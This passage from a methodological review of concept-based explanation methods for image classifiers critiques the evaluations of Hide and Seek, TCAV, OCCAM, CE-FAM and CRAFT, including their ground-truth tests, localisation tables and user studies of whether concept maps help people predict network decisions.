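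Tokas and Nair point out that TCAV estimates how much the output changes per unit of a concept, while Hide and Seek measures the total change when the concept disappears. Their ground truth is a total change too, which put TCAV at another disadvantage. The two quantities can rank concepts differently, as in the zebra example, so TCAV could estimate its own quantity correctly and still correlate poorly with the ground truth.

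These results don't show that query access is better than open access. Someone with the weights can also run Hide and Seek, or measure the effect of removing a concept inside the network with occlusion on u ↦ h(uWᵀ). A comparison with occlusion would have been more informative about the value of access.

### When the ground truth works like the method

Like the ground truth, Hide and Seek hides part of an image and measures the fall in the output, so the two can share the same errors. Suppose a classifier ignores hats and earrings, but any patch over a face lowers its confidence because the image looks unusual. A hat covers more of the picture than an earring, so the ground truth would rank "hat" above "earring". If Hide and Seek also hid a larger area for the hat, it would produce the same ranking, and the match would count as accuracy.

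The test is only partly circular. The ground truth for CelebA uses outlines drawn by people, while Hide and Seek has to find the concepts with SigLIP. The correlation therefore tests whether SigLIP finds suitable images and regions, but not whether hiding a region is a good way to measure a concept's importance.

For COCO-Stuff, even the regions are uncertain. Tokas and Nair tuned the detector on 1,000 images, but only for concepts that share a name with one of COCO's 80 kinds of object. Its boxes overlapped the true ones by 67% on average. They had no such check for "black" and "blurry", which are also on the list of concepts.

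Tokas and Nair acknowledge that the similarity might inflate their scores, and they added the earlier test with coloured blocks to address this. For each of the 11 classifiers in that test, they compared accuracy on unmarked images with accuracy on images marked at the rate used in training. The average score of the real concepts should fall as the gap between the two accuracies grows.

Hide and Seek's average score correlated strongly with the gap, at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The three versions of the PCBM gave inconsistent results, and two of them correlated positively with the gap on one dataset and negatively on the other.

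The accuracy gap involves no masking, so the experiment shows that the scores respond to a real change in the classifier. It only partly answers the concern, because it tests the concepts' average score and not their ranking, which Tokas and Nair tell users to rely on. If the scores were shuffled among the concepts, so that "earring" got the score for "hat", the average would be the same and the method would still pass.

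Hiding random regions might pass the test too, because the output of a classifier that depends almost entirely on the block will change little when a mask covers anything else, whether or not the mask hides a concept. The random-region check would show whether this happens. TCAV's failure is also unsurprising if Tokas and Nair used its standard score, which ignores the size of the derivatives.

The similar experiment with coloured letters in *Visual-TCAV* is more convincing in one respect. It scored the letters and the objects separately, so it could show whether the method credited the right concept. A stronger test of Hide and Seek would be to train classifiers that each depend on one named concept, such as glasses, and check whether that concept ranks first.

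### OCCAM against CE-FAM

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM, which only queries the classifier, with CE-FAM, which uses its feature maps and gradients. For each network, they used the same procedure to remove the regions each method found in 15,380 images from Broden, a collection with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. The table gives the fall in the predicted class's probability as a percentage of its original value.

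| Network | Average fall, CE-FAM | Average fall, OCCAM | Largest fall per image, CE-FAM | Largest fall per image, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. Russo and colleagues interpret the larger falls as a sign of better identification of the evidence behind each prediction.

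The size of the regions could explain the difference equally well. The comparison excludes only regions that cover at least 99% of the image, so either method could remove nearly the whole image. OCCAM often removes whole objects, as in the earlier macaw example. The largest fall also tends to grow with the number of concepts tested, so a method that produces more concepts per image has an advantage. Removing random regions of equal area would show how much of each fall is due to size.

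The averages also count every rise in probability as zero. If removing irrelevant regions raised the probability by 10% half the time and lowered it by 10% the other half, the average fall would be 5%, although the true average change would be zero.

Russo and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet-S, where each photograph comes with an outline of its main object. The share of energy is the fraction of a map's total intensity that lies inside the outline. The hit rate is again the share of maps that score above 0.5.

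| Network | Share of energy, CE-FAM | Share of energy, OCCAM | Hit rate, CE-FAM | Hit rate, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ResNet18 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

OCCAM is better on ResNet18, CE-FAM is better on the vision transformer, and each is better on one of the two measures for ResNet50. Russo and colleagues therefore overstate the transformer result when they say that OCCAM matches or surpasses earlier methods.

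These results also required more than query access. OCCAM returns an outline with no variation inside it, so Russo and colleagues multiplied each outline by the classifier's Grad-CAM map, which requires gradients, to make the comparison possible. Even so, OCCAM's figures barely change between networks, while CE-FAM's hit rate ranges from 0.53 to 0.78. This is probably because SAM 3 draws the same outline whichever classifier the user wants to explain. The test therefore mainly measures how well SAM 3 outlines objects.

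Whole objects are also the easiest concepts to locate. In its evaluation on Broden, *CE-FAM* found 44% of objects on a ResNet50 but only 19% of parts and 11% of colours, even when the score counted the best of four candidate maps. The ImageNet-S results therefore provide little evidence about concepts such as "blue feather".

### Do concept maps help people?

Fel and colleagues' user study of CRAFT measures how well people predict a network's decisions, so it needs no ground truth about concepts. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After a practice session and a quiz, each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they saw five images with the network's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions for seven new images without explanations.

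Each person saw one type of explanation for one task. Some saw CRAFT's concepts with concept attribution maps, some saw only CRAFT's concepts, and others saw concepts from ACE. Each group had 22 to 32 people. The appendix gives a total of 84 for the husky and wolf task, but the three groups add up to 76.

The scores are accuracies relative to people who saw no explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
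|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) | 1.13 (saliency, SmoothGrad) | 1.00 (saliency) |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The maps probably helped on one task, huskies and wolves, where accuracy was 94.5% with maps and 84.8% without them. This difference would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points if everyone in a group were equally good at the task, but people vary, so the real uncertainty is larger. For leaves the difference was 1.5 points, less than its standard error, and for foxes the group without maps did slightly better.

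A concept's location may be unusually useful for telling huskies from wolves because the classifier was deliberately biased. In the original version of this task, the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a map makes it easy to see that a concept belongs to the background. Location may add little when two species differ in subtle features of the same body part.

The maps in this study came from Grad-CAM, so the table also shows what combining Grad-CAM with concepts adds to using either alone. On huskies and wolves, ordinary Grad-CAM scored 1.34, concepts alone scored 1.38 and the two together scored 1.53. However, Fel and colleagues list participants only for the three concept groups, so the heatmap scores apparently come from the earlier study whose design they followed. Comparing CRAFT with and without maps is more reliable because both groups belonged to the same study.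 None of the groups saw concept maps made by occlusion or another black-box method, so the results can't be used to determine whether white-box or black-box methods produce more useful maps.

On the fox task, people who saw CRAFT's explanations answered correctly about 52% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 60% for those who saw none. Poor explanations can therefore do harm. Fel draws the same conclusion from the uninformative heatmaps, which marked visually striking areas regardless of what the classifier used.

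### Later user studies

Geng and colleagues repeated the benchmark with 465 participants, replacing the leaf task with one on otters and beavers. They report that VisionLogic scored higher than both CRAFT and ACE on all three tasks, and that the difference was statistically significant on the husky/wolf and otter/beaver tasks. No explanation beat the baseline on the fox task, as in the original benchmark.

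The scores aren't comparable between the two studies. Without explanations, Geng and colleagues' participants answered correctly about 86% of the time on the foxes, compared with 60% in the CRAFT study. Because the score is relative to this baseline, perfect accuracy would have given a score of only 1.17. The maximum on huskies and wolves was 1.47, so CRAFT could not have repeated its earlier score of 1.53. The accuracies are a better basis for comparing such studies.

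Fewer studies have examined what maps add. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used control groups to measure how showing a concept's location affects people's understanding of it, and reported that users found FaCT's concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five candidate concepts matched it. Participants could choose up to three, so someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. Both studies test whether people understand the concepts, but people can understand a concept that the network doesn't use.

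A study can separate understanding from correctness by making some explanations wrong on purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a simulated classifier whose evidence the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants saw heatmaps that overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and predicted the classifier's answers. A similar study could move some concept maps to the wrong place to test whether people benefit from the correct location or just from having something highlighted.

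Some researchers replace the participants with language models, which is faster than recruiting people. *ConSim* (2025) tests whether a language model can predict another model's outputs when given concept-based explanations of that model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicated and extended this work, warns that the language model can predict the outputs without using the explanations. For example, it can often guess a sentiment classifier's answer by judging the film review itself. The experiment therefore needs a version without explanations for comparison, and it is most informative on inputs where the classifier makes mistakes that a good reader wouldn't.
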